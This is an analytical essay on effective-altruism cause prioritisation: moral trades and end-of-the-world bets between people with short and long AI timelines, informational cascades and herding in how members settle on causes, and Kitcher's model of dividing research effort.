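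Moral trade is an exchange of this kind, which leaves both parties better off by their own moral views. It can work even between opponents. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control and Christopher plans to give the same amount to a campaign for it. The gifts would roughly cancel out, so both do better if they give the money to Oxfam, a charity they both like.

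Some effective altruists have proposed similar exchanges between people with short and long AI timelines. Ord's definition requires a difference in moral views, so it doesn't strictly cover these exchanges if the two sides disagree only about what will happen. But Ord points out that differences in belief also give people a reason to trade, as when investors disagree about what a share will be worth. Trades over beliefs are usually bets, in which each side expects to win and one of them will be wrong, whereas Victoria and Paul can both stay happy with their deal whatever happens.

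### A trade in money

Alice has short timelines and wants AI safety to get more money while there is still time. Bob has long timelines and prefers global health. They agree that Bob will give $100,000 to AI safety now, and that Alice will give $X to global health after 2030 if AI has not transformed the world by then.

Alice puts the chance of a transformation at 80 percent, so she sees a 20 percent chance that she will have to pay. The trade suits her if X is below $500,000, because her expected cost of 0.2 × X is then less than the $100,000 her cause receives. Bob puts the chance of a transformation at 10 percent. The trade suits him if X is above about $111,000, because the 0.9 × X he expects global health to get is then more than the $100,000 he gives up. Any amount in between suits both of them. At $200,000, for example, Alice expects to give up $40,000 in return for $100,000, and Bob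 expects global health to get $180,000 in return for his $100,000.

Bob also has to consider whether Alice will pay. If he thinks she has a 50 percent chance of defaulting, he expects only 0.45 × X and needs X to be at least $222,000. If he thinks she is less than 22 percent likely to pay, no amount she could sincerely offer is enough. A larger offer may not reassure him either, since someone who doesn't intend to pay can promise any amount.

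These limits leave out interest and any value each sees in the other's cause. If both could earn 5 percent a year after inflation for four years, the limits would rise by about 22 percent, to roughly $135,000 and $608,000. If Bob thinks a dollar for AI safety does a fifth as much good as a dollar for global health, he gives up only $80,000 worth of good, and his minimum without interest falls to about $89,000.

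The parties also have to agree on what counts as a transformation. Human extinction is the easiest condition to check, but Alice may think that AI has an 80 percent chance of transforming the world and only a 40 percent chance of killing everyone. If only extinction cancels her debt, she thinks there is a 60 percent chance she will have to repay it, so she can offer at most $167,000. Bob thinks extinction is very unlikely and will accept a little over $100,000. They can still trade, but with much less to gain.

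### A trade in careers

People can also trade their work. For example, a virologist might have short timelines and fear AI most, while a machine-learning researcher has long timelines and fears a pandemic most. Each would produce 10 units of work in their own field and 3 in the other's.

| | Researcher stays in AI | Researcher moves to pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| **Virologist stays in pandemics** | AI 10, pandemics 10 | AI 0, pandemics 13 |
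| **Virologist moves to AI** | AI 13, pandemics 0 | AI 3, pandemics 3 |

If the virologist and the AI researcher each move to the risk they fear most, each risk gets 3 units of work. If both stay where they have a comparative advantage, each risk gets 10. But if the virologist cares only about AI, she adds 3 units to AI work by moving, whatever the researcher does. The same is true of the researcher if he cares only about pandemics. They are then in a prisoner's dilemma and need an agreement to stay in their own fields.

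They need a trade only if their convictions are strong. If the virologist moves, she gives up 10 units of pandemic work for 3 of AI work. By her own values, that is worthwhile only if she thinks a unit of AI work does more than 3.3 times as much good as a unit of pandemic work. Otherwise she should stay without asking for anything in return.

This trade has an advantage over Alice and Bob's, because neither party has to lose when it becomes clear who was right. If dangerous AI arrives soon, the world will have had 10 units of work on it instead of 3, and the same is true of a pandemic. Each party can also check whether the other is still in the job, and leave if not. Ord notes that such checks turn a single prisoner's dilemma into a repeated one, which gives both sides a reason to keep their word if they expect enough further rounds. Someone with very short timelines may not expect enough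 rounds to have that reason.

Each would find it harder to know what the other would have done without the deal. The researcher may never have seriously considered retraining in virology, in which case the virologist gives up her move and gets nothing in return. Ord calls the confidence they need "counterfactual trust", and thinks contracts can do little to provide it. He also worries that people might start eating meat in the hope that someone will pay them to stop, and a virologist could similarly exaggerate her wish to leave.

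*Timeline Swapping*, a short forum proposal, applies the idea within AI safety. An experienced machine-learning researcher expects the critical period in 20 to 30 years, so she spends much of her time building the AI safety community. A newer, less skilled researcher thinks the critical period has already begun, so he considers a job that is useful now but will teach him little. According to the proposal, both would be better off if each worked as if the other's timelines were right.

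That depends on what each can produce. Say the experienced researcher can do either 10 units of urgent work or 8 of long-term work, while the newcomer can do either 2 of urgent work or 6 of long-term work.

| | Urgent work | Long-term work |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own timelines | 2 | 8 |
| They swap completely | 10 | 6 |
| The newcomer swaps and the experienced researcher splits her time equally | 5 | 10 |

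A complete swap leaves the experienced researcher worse off by her own beliefs, because she was better than the newcomer at long-term work too. A partial swap helps both. Another remedy, from Ord's paper, is for the person who gains more to redirect some donations to the other's favourite charity.

### Bets that people have made

There seem to be no well-documented career swaps of this kind, but several people have made the money trade, usually with extinction as the condition. The economist Bryan Caplan describes the first of these in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan thinks the danger from AI is fanciful, while Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, fears that AI will end the world. An ordinary bet would be useless to Yudkowsky because he couldn't collect if he won. So Caplan paid him $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky will repay $200 if there are still biological humans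 on the Earth's surface in 2030.

The other three bets in the table are with Greg Colbourn, a donor who supports PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more advanced AI. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes the largest. Vasco Grilo had given most of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to favour animal welfare. He put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year, while Colbourn thought advanced AI was at most five years away and about 90 percent likely to end in doom. Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI, and Colbourn promised to send twice as much to Grilo or an organisation of his choice. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) records a similar arrangement, and *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports a bet on nearly the same terms as Yudkowsky's.

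All the repayments in the table rise with inflation. The last column gives the yearly interest rate, after inflation, that the pessimist pays if the world survives.

| Parties | Paid at the start | Repaid if humanity survives | Implied interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 in January 2030 | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in January 2028 | 21% |
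| bruce and Colbourn, 2025 | $5,000 | $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028 | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 in January 2030 | over 19% |

The sums are small compared with the community's spending, and only the first instalment to bruce has come due, so these bets provide little evidence about whether people pay.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of the biggest recent bet, which five people agreed to in August. Unlike in the earlier bets, no one paid anything in advance. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that at some point by the end of 2033, US output per person will be at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached up to a year earlier. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it won't. At these odds, MacAskill's side should expect to profit if it thinks the chance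 is above 20 percent. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks.

Alice wouldn't find this very useful, because AI safety would get the money only after growth had exploded. People disagree about how useful money would be by then. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025) started a discussion of this on the movement's forum. Tristan Cook guessed that capital would probably stop being useful after superintelligence, while Caleb Maresca thought that wealth might matter more if AI replaced most workers and left billions of people in need of help. Alice and Bob avoid much of this problem, since Alice's cause gets its money at the start.

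### Collecting the debt

Bob has to wait years for Alice to pay. In 2031 she will probably still think that AI safety does more good than global health, so paying Bob's charity will seem wasteful to her. Ord observes that under most forms of consequentialism, which judge acts by their results, she should not pay if no one could enforce the deal and her reputation wouldn't suffer. This is a problem for a community in which many people want to do whatever has the best results.

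One commenter suggested to Colbourn that someone who still expected the world to end soon might think it better to spend the money on preventing that than to repay it. Colbourn replied that AI is so dangerous because of people who grab short-term gains at everyone's expense. Grilo expected the risk from AI to look much the same at the end of 2027 as in 2024, so he didn't think Colbourn would become more desperate. He still allowed for some risk of not being repaid in full, and expected to get 90 percent of the promised benefit. He needed only 60 percent to do better than by investing the money at 5 percent a year.

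Reputation may be enough to secure €10,000 between people who move in the same circles. It is also the only security for the $300,000 in the growth bet, which has no escrow (money that a third party holds until the result is known). Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that requires even more trust. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI has dramatically changed the world economy by the end of 2044, and Caplan, his opponent, decides whether it has.

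Larger trades need firmer guarantees of payment. Colbourn said he would go as high as $250,000, and several people offered to take the other side, but they struggled to find a way to guarantee his payment. He offered his house as security, but someone who had consulted a lawyer had told him the contract would probably be unenforceable. bruce published a legal template that treats the repayment as a conditional gift, though without any assurance that a court would uphold it.

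Escrow would protect the optimist but defeat much of the trade's purpose. If Colbourn had to lock up €20,000 so that PauseAI could have €10,000 now, he could give PauseAI the €20,000 instead. He answered that he thought humanity had about an even chance of surviving and wanted to have money if it did. That is a fair reply, but locking money away makes less sense the closer a person is to being certain of extinction. Security works better if the pessimist has something valuable that she can't easily spend, such as a house or future earnings.

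### Why not borrow from a bank?

Banks already lend against houses and future earnings. If Alice takes out a loan and gives the money to AI safety now, she has to repay it only if the world carries on. She doesn't need to find someone with long timelines or write an unusual contract. Another commenter calculated that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000 and repaid about €15,000 four years later, instead of €20,000 plus inflation.

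Colbourn had no stable income, so he couldn't get a bank loan. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10 percent a year, but the rate might rise and he might lose his collateral. He also said his main motive was to show publicly how seriously he took the danger, which a private loan wouldn't do. He expected his risky investments to more than double in value if humanity survived. So we can't infer from the terms how likely he thought extinction was. We can't infer Caplan's estimate from the terms of the 2017 bet either, because he considered it mainly a bet that interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent after inflation. At that rate, he could have doubled his $100 without Yudkowsky.

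Caplan has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the years they think are left, which he thinks pessimists would do if they took their view seriously. But someone who is 80 percent sure that the world is about to change still sees a one in five chance of having to repay everything, perhaps by selling her home. Many of the people Caplan has in mind also care more about preventing the catastrophe than about enjoying themselves beforehand.

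A trade with Bob is therefore worthwhile for Alice only if he offers better terms than a bank. He might, if he knows her well enough to lend without security or is willing to give her more time to repay when money is short. But each of these concessions would increase his own risk. Before looking for a partner, Alice should check whether she has savings that she plans to donate in the 2030s, because she can give those now. Borrowing is a weaker substitute for the career trade, since a loan might pay for another researcher, but money may not attract the best candidates.

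### Whether the parties should argue first

If X is $200,000, Alice and Bob expect to gain $140,000 between them, but only because they assign different odds to a transformation. A bystander who put the chance of a transformation at 50 percent would see a payment of $100,000 in one direction and an expected payment of $100,000 in the other.

Each of them should also consider what the other knows. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people can't keep disagreeing if they start from the same assumptions and their current estimates are common knowledge between them. Real people can keep disagreeing because they start from different assumptions. Still, if Bob is as well informed as Alice, his willingness to bet is some evidence that she is wrong.

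Late in 2026, well-informed people still disagreed widely about AI timelines. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, the podcaster expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027, largely because of how quickly it had advanced in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as giving a one in three chance that without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

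Two weeks after his essay, Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo thought it more than 50 percent likely that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the probability at around 20 percent, and his median date for full automation was 2040. They disagree mainly about what happens once AI does AI research. Kokotajlo expects this to speed up progress greatly, while Erdil doubts that better software on a fixed stock of computers would keep leading to further improvement for long enough. Each had heard the other's case. Patel found that they agreed on more than he had expected, and neither considered the difference in their probabilities huge.

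But the size of the difference matters a lot for a trade. The table shows which repayments would suit both sides for the same $100,000.

| Chance of transformation, short-timelines side / long-timelines side | Repayments that suit both if payment is certain | Repayments that suit both if the lender expects a half chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 10% (Alice and Bob) | $111,000 to $500,000 | $222,000 to $500,000 |
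| 62.5% / 27.5% (after each moves halfway to the average) | $138,000 to $267,000 | none |
| 50% / 20% (close to Kokotajlo and Erdil) | $125,000 to $200,000 | none |
| 45% / 45% (after they agree) | no gain at any amount | none |

So Alice and Bob can trade on bad terms only because they disagree so strongly. If each gave some weight to the other's opinion, or if they were only as far apart as Kokotajlo and Erdil, they would need good security. Talking first is sensible, since an afternoon's conversation might remove the disagreement before they spend money on it.

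The virologist and the machine-learning researcher have less reason to delay. If they come to agree about the risks, both will usually want to stay where they are, because neither will think the other field is more than 3.3 times as important. If they don't agree, the trade still keeps them there. A later change of mind could still undo the deal. If the researcher revised his timelines as quickly as Patel did, he would want to work on AI anyway, and the virologist would no longer get anything in return for continuing to work on pandemics.

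### Who should prepare for which timelines

Even two people with the same beliefs might do best by preparing for different dates. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, separates how likely a scenario is from how much good someone can do if it happens. It considers scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

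People often argue for concentrating on the shortest timelines because, if AI arrives soon, fewer others will have time to help and an AI takeover is more likely. Forethought replies that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. Its two authors each multiplied four probabilities to estimate the chance that the future would be close to the best possible without a takeover. Their estimates appear in order, separated by a slash.

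| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tiny group doesn't seize nearly all power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have influence | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
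| **Value of the future, out of 1** | **0.21 / 0.044** | **0.27 / 0.068** | **0.14 / 0.043** |

Both authors rate the 2035 future highest. In 2027, a sudden jump in AI abilities would make it easier for a few people to seize power, and by 2045 China or another authoritarian state would be more likely to lead. On the first author's numbers, the 2035 future is 29 percent more valuable than the 2027 one and 93 percent more valuable than the 2045 one. On the second author's numbers, it is 54 and 58 percent more valuable. The 93 percent figure is probably too high, because the first author's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. Using 0.16 would reduce it to 75 percent.

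The authors' estimates of how good the 2027 future would be differ by a factor of about five, so their similar ratios only modestly support the result. They also admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. By their estimates, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to justify favouring short timelines.

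Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy experts who can start at once may well meet that test, and should prepare for short timelines. Funders probably don't meet it, because nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027. By 2035, new organisations could grow and train people, and donors might be able to pay for large numbers of AI workers that humans still control. Forethought therefore suggests that funders plan for 2035 timelines. It tentatively suggests 2045 timelines for people working to make the future better if there is no takeover, since humanity is more likely to avoid one on long timelines.

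These comparisons leave out how likely each date is. Someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027 would need to be able to cut the risk 2.6 to 3 times as much on the short timeline as on the long one to justify preparing for 2027. So a researcher with long timelines may reasonably prepare for 2035 even if her skills would be more useful in 2027, and a funder with short timelines may reasonably rush out grants even if his money would do more over a decade.

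These two could make a good trade. The researcher would take on urgent work, and the funder would put some money into training and institutions that would be useful in the 2030s. Each would get more of the work they think the world needs than they could provide themselves. They could renew the arrangement every year, so neither would have to trust the other to do their part in 2031.

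## Whether agreement on a cause is evidence or copying

Before they trade, Alice and Bob can each treat the other's opinion as evidence. The biology graduate has far more opinions to consider. Suppose she joins an effective altruism group and finds that nearly everyone in it ranks AI risk above pandemics. If two of them studied the question and the rest copied them, she has learned little more than what those two think.

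### How a cascade starts

People can end up following each other like this even if none of them is lazy or wants to fit in. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) describes what happens when people choose in a fixed order and each can see what earlier people chose but not why. Sooner or later an informational cascade begins, in which people rationally ignore their own evidence and follow their predecessors.

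Suppose newcomers choose between AI risk and pandemics one at a time, with no initial view of which is more important. Each looks into the question and gets a private signal that points to the right cause 70 percent of the time. The first person follows her signal. The second also follows his own, because even if it conflicts with her choice, the evidence is evenly balanced and he may as well trust his signal.

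If both chose AI risk, the third person can infer that both signals favoured it. Two signals are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. So when the first two people agree, they are right with probability 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5 percent. If the third person's own signal favours pandemics, it cancels one of theirs and leaves her 70 percent confident in AI risk. She should therefore choose AI risk whichever cause her signal favours. The fourth person knows this, so he learns nothing from her choice, and he and everyone after him are in the same position she was in.

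In 15.5 percent of such runs (0.09/0.58), everyone from the third person on chooses wrongly. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that a person with evenly balanced evidence tosses a coin, which makes the second choice less informative and raises the share of wrong cascades to about 25 percent. The table compares the 15.5 percent with the results of a vote in which everyone follows their own signal.

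| How the group decides | Chance that it picks the wrong cause |
|---|---|
| Cascade of any length | 15.5% |
| Vote among 5 people | 16.3% |
| Vote among 11 people | 7.8% |
| Vote among 25 people | 1.7% |
| Vote among 101 people | about 0.001% |

A cascade of a thousand people is thus about as reliable as a vote among five.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives an extreme example with two restaurants. People start out thinking that restaurant A is very slightly more likely to be better. Of 100 people, 99 then get signals that favour B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, so he falls back on the initial view and picks A, and everyone else does the same. If he had followed his own signal, the third person would have seen that the evidence favoured B, and everyone after her would have gone there. Banerjee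 calls this harm to later people a "herd externality". People who did not yet know their places in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

A cascade is also fragile, because the case for AI risk still rests on two signals however many people have joined. If someone publishes a finding against that case that is as strong as one private signal, the next newcomer whose own signal favours pandemics will choose pandemics. A thousand independent judgements would easily outweigh the same finding.

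Many effective altruists publish their reasoning at length, so others can see more than their choices. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, compare the standard model, in which people see only earlier choices, with one in which they also see earlier signals. In the second model, evidence keeps accumulating and people eventually settle on the right option. A community that publishes its reasoning should be closer to that case, provided that its members publish new evidence, since ten essays that all rely on the same estimate of AI risk amount to one signal.

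Causes also have diminishing returns, unlike the restaurants in Banerjee's example, where the food is as good however many people eat there. In the model with two causes, suppose the graduate finds the community split 75/25 between AI risk and pandemics, but isn't sure which cause has weight 3 and which has weight 1. She thinks a cascade produced the split, so she is 84.5 percent confident that AI risk has weight 3. The marginal return on AI risk is 0.04 if the community is right and 0.013 if it is wrong, for an expected value of 0.036. The marginal return on pandemics is 0.04 if the community is right and 0.12 if it is wrong, for an expected value of 0.052. She should therefore work on pandemics, even though she thinks AI risk is probably more important.

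If everyone shared her doubt, the best split would be about 67/33. By her estimate, staying at 75/25 would waste only about 1.5 percent of the community's effort. But if one cause were thirty times as important as the other, and the community had divided its effort as if it were certain which one mattered more, it would waste more than 15 percent.

### Copying to protect a career

People in a cascade believe they are making the best choice. By contrast, Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, describe reputational herding, in which managers copy each other's investments because they worry about their reputations in the labour market. They may do so even when they have good private information against an investment. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, explains that in this model able managers each see a piece of the same truth, while the others see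 only noise. Able managers therefore tend to agree, and a manager who makes the same mistake as everyone else can share the blame.

Suppose, for example, that half of all researchers are able, that two able researchers always reach the same view, and that any other pair agrees half the time. An employer who takes their stated views at face value will think a researcher 60 percent likely to be able if she agrees with a colleague, but only 33 percent likely if she disagrees. A junior researcher who privately favours pandemics then has a strong incentive to say that she favours AI risk. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) show that concern for reputation is enough to cause herding in nearly all cases, even if able people don't tend to see the same things.

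Funding can produce conformity even among people who don't care about their reputations. If a researcher would rather work on pandemics but can find a grant only for AI risk, newcomers can infer the funder's beliefs from her job, but not her own. In August 2023, before a meeting of leading figures in the movement, the organisers asked 41 people how far their organisations' priorities ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The average answer was 4.4 on a scale from 1 (no deference) to 7 (total deference). Average deference to the Centre for Effective Altruism was 2.1. These answers don't show whether the organisations trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement or needed its money.

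### Experiments on copying

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the standard laboratory test of cascades in 1997. They secretly chose one of two urns, one with two thirds light balls and the other with two thirds dark. Six people took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and announce which urn they thought it came from. Those who were right earned money. In the main version, the draws made a cascade possible in 56 rounds, and one formed in 41.

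This shows that people will go against their own evidence to follow others, but not that they calculate as the theory assumes. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their experimental data much better than rational updating did. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, reproduced the cascades and again saw substantial cascades when they rewarded people for conforming. When other economists ran much longer queues, cascades kept collapsing and forming again, and reversals more often went from the wrong answer to the right one than the other way. Real people seem to trust their own evidence more than they should under the theory, which makes some of their own guesses worse but helps the people who guess after them.

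Nobody knows the right answer about causes, as researchers do in an urn experiment, so the movement may have more in common with a market for music. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts let 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the others at random among eight separate "worlds" and also showed them how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

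In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular ones less popular than among people who chose independently. The hits also differed from world to world. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs, judged by the independent group's downloads, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

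If copying works the same way for causes as for songs, it is unlikely to make effective altruism adopt a really bad cause, but it could decide which of several good ones ranks first. Choosing a career matters more than downloading a song, so people presumably look harder before following others. But Salganik and colleagues could compare eight histories, and effective altruism has only one, so nobody can see which cause its members would favour if different people had joined first.

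### Why engaged members have different priorities

In the 2024 EA Survey, about 1,850 people rated how much of the movement's resources each cause should get. AI risk and global health received the highest ratings. Self-reported engagement predicted the ratings more strongly than age, years of involvement, ethnicity, gender or student status did. Highly engaged members gave higher ratings than less engaged members to AI risk, animal welfare and building the movement itself, and lower ratings to climate change and global health.

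One explanation is that people who spend years reading about AI risk and talking to those who work on it come to find the arguments convincing. Respondents tended to agree that they had learned a lot from members with different priorities. Those who rated AI risk highly were also more likely to accept ideas that support prioritising it, such as the view that effects on the very long-term future matter most.

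But the same pattern could appear if nobody ever changed their mind. People who already worry about AI find jobs, conferences and friends in the movement and become more engaged, while people who care most about climate change find less to do there and drift away. A survey that compares different people at one moment can't distinguish this selection from learning.

Engaged members may also be deferring to each other. In *Deference Culture in EA*, Joey (2022) reports often meeting highly involved people who defer on their cause area or career without having investigated it. Joey accepts that a newcomer with little time should follow GiveWell's advice, but is more critical of an imaginary member who has spent several hundred hours on effective altruism and knows of opportunities that others have missed. She still divides her donations equally among the movement's funds because she assumes the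 grantmakers know better.

*Epistemic deference*, a page of notes, quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris admitting that he had mostly not thought about cause prioritisation himself, but had made friends with people he trusted on it and let them convince him. This is partly deference and partly learning, since they presumably gave him arguments.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Joey that effective altruists may defer no more than law students or other groups, and may only be more open about it. Another commenter answered that effective altruists still defer a lot by their own standards. Kokotajlo agreed, and said he was particularly frustrated by how much people deferred on AI timelines.

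Stefan Schubert took the opposite view. He thinks people naturally give their own beliefs too much weight, and that many effective altruists would do more good if they moved closer to the movement's consensus. Joey objected that experienced people had advised against starting some very valuable organisations, citing Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people found new charities, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed in a fraud five months later, so that example now supports Schubert.

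Schubert recommends giving other people's beliefs the same weight as one's own, but another commenter, Emrik, pointed out that this can be a mistake when people have separate evidence. Suppose two people each give a claim a 10 percent chance of being true. One studies it and moves to 50 percent. The other studies separate evidence and moves to 40 percent. Averaging their views gives 45 percent. But the first person's evidence multiplied the odds by nine and the second's multiplied them by six, so if they combine it they should both move to 86 percent. This jump would be unjustified if they had read the same papers. Joey adds that research institutes tend to hire people who already share their outlook, so agreement among their staff may be weaker evidence than one would expect from the hours spent on a question.

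Joey and Schubert can both be right, because following others can be good for the person who does it and bad for those who come later. In the worked case, the third person has a 70 percent chance of choosing the right cause if she follows the first two against her own signal, and only a 30 percent chance if she follows her signal. Choosing pandemics would tell later newcomers what her evidence was, but it would lower her chance of being right. She can instead take the AI job and write that her own evidence pointed to pandemics, which gives newcomers the same information without lowering that chance. Someone who wants the whole community to do as much good as possible should want to do this.

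*Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics*, an essay by a blogger who now works at Forethought, is more reassuring about the movement's leaders. The blogger used to wonder whether members had adopted the movement's main ideas because they were accurate or because they spread easily, but became more and more impressed by the leaders' decisions after getting to know them. This is some evidence that the consensus is right, but it doesn't show that agreement among a thousand people is stronger evidence than agreement among a few leaders, because people who copy a careful leader add no independent judgement.

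### The public evidence about AI

The best argument that members did not copy one another is that shared evidence gave them good reason to move towards AI risk at the same time. They could all see AI systems improving, and by late 2026 that evidence was much stronger than when most of them joined. People with little reason to copy the movement have also responded to the same evidence, as Patel did when he shortened his timelines.

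If this is why people agree, the number who agree is not very important. A thousand people who have read the same result have only one result between them, although a misreading is less likely if they have all read it carefully. The graduate loses little, since she can examine public evidence herself.

Rapid progress is a strong reason to expect powerful AI soon, but she also needs to know how dangerous it will be and how much one more person can do about it. Recent progress also can't explain everything in the surveys. Members' ratings of AI risk have risen steadily since the first survey in 2015, which was long before the recent breakthroughs. The people who moved early were either better forecasters or luckier. Ratings of animal welfare have also risen steadily, without comparable news.

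In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on existential risk asked attendees when there would be a 50 percent chance of AI that could do more than 90 percent of jobs. Half of the 59 whose answers they published chose a year between 2031 and 2036. In 2023, other researchers had asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences about full automation, and the middle half of the answers ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. AI advanced a lot between the two surveys and the questions differed, but a range of five years is still strikingly narrow. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their views and given them essays by central figures in the movement before polling them. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays.

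### Data that would separate the explanations

Several of these explanations for agreement can be true at once, since the same person may have learned something, followed a friend and needed a grant, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | Data to collect | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from arguments | The same people's ratings each year, and what they read in between | Ratings change after people read new arguments |
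| Selection | Ratings when people join, and a record of who leaves | Individuals' ratings stay the same, but people who favour climate change leave sooner |
| Shared public evidence | Dated forecasts from members and from informed outsiders | Both groups change their forecasts after the same news |
| Informational cascade | Estimates before and after people see others' choices without the reasons | People move towards whatever choices they saw |
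| Reputational herding | Signed and anonymous answers to the same question | People disagree more when they are anonymous |
| Conformity to funders | Members' jobs and private ratings before and after a funder leaves a cause | People change jobs but not their private ratings |

The test for cascades could borrow from the laboratory experiment in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (Kariv, 2004), which recorded people's beliefs as well as their choices. Recording both can show whether someone who goes along with the group would still change course if her own evidence were strong enough. An introductory course on effective altruism could have students estimate the importance of each cause in private, then show a random half of them what earlier students chose. If only that half moved towards the earlier choices, those students would be copying.

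The effect of reputation is harder to isolate, because people with good reputations may also be better informed. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* therefore compares stock analysts who won an award with runners-up of similar ability. In its model, a strong reputation makes people less likely to herd, because they trust their own signals more and being wrong would harm them less. A grantmaker could similarly compare researchers who narrowly won several years of secure funding with those who narrowly missed it. If the winners became more willing to disagree with the consensus, some of the earlier agreement probably came from caution.

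The graduate can't wait for these studies, but she can ask the people around her what convinced them and trace their answers back to the original evidence. If thirty of them mention the same two reports, she should read the reports and give little weight to how many people agree.

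## Whether a mixed community does better than a uniform one

Suppose the graduate reads the two reports and comes to agree with the majority. The community might still do better if some members worked on the less promising option. One reason is diminishing returns. Another, studied by philosophers of science, is that nobody knows beforehand which approach will work, and a community that has put everyone on one approach has no alternative under way if that approach fails.

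### Two methods for one problem

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines eighteenth-century chemists choosing between the old phlogiston theory of burning and Lavoisier's new chemistry. One day in 1787, an experiment raises the probability of the new chemistry from 49 to 51 percent. If every chemist works on the likelier theory, they all switch at once. Each chemist chooses reasonably, but anyone in charge of the whole field would want some chemists working on each theory.

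Kitcher's main model has two methods for finding the structure of a molecule, X-ray photography and building models by guesswork. A method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it, *n*, and levels off:

chance of success = *p* · (1 − e^(−*kn*))

Here *p* is the highest chance of success the method can reach, and *k* measures how quickly that chance rises as more people join. Kitcher assumes that at most one method will succeed, so the community's chance is the sum of the two methods' chances. Suppose there are 20 chemists, *k* is 0.2, and *p* is 60 percent for X-rays and 30 percent for model-building.

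| How the chemists choose | X-rays / models | X-rays succeed | Models succeed | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the more promising method | 20 / 0 | 58.9% | 0% | 58.9% |
| Everyone tries to win a prize | 15 / 5 | 57.0% | 19.0% | 76.0% |
| Best split | 12 / 8 | 54.6% | 23.9% | 78.5% |

Moving eight chemists from X-rays to model-building takes about four points from the X-ray method and adds almost 24 to model-building. The X-ray method would have to be about 45 times as promising before all 20 chemists should use it.

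Much of this gain comes from the assumption that the methods can't both succeed. If their chances were independent, the best split would be 13/7 and would succeed 65.6 percent of the time, a gain of about 7 points instead of 20. The gain would be even smaller if the two methods were likely to fail for the same reason.

### Would altruists need a prize?

The prize-seekers in the table are what Kitcher calls "ruthless egoists". They care only about making the discovery themselves, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to make it. When all 20 use X-rays, each has a 2.9 percent chance of the prize. The first to switch to model-building would have a 5.4 percent chance, so one chemist switches, and others follow until the split is 15/5. As a group, selfish chemists therefore do much better than chemists who all choose the method with the best prospects.

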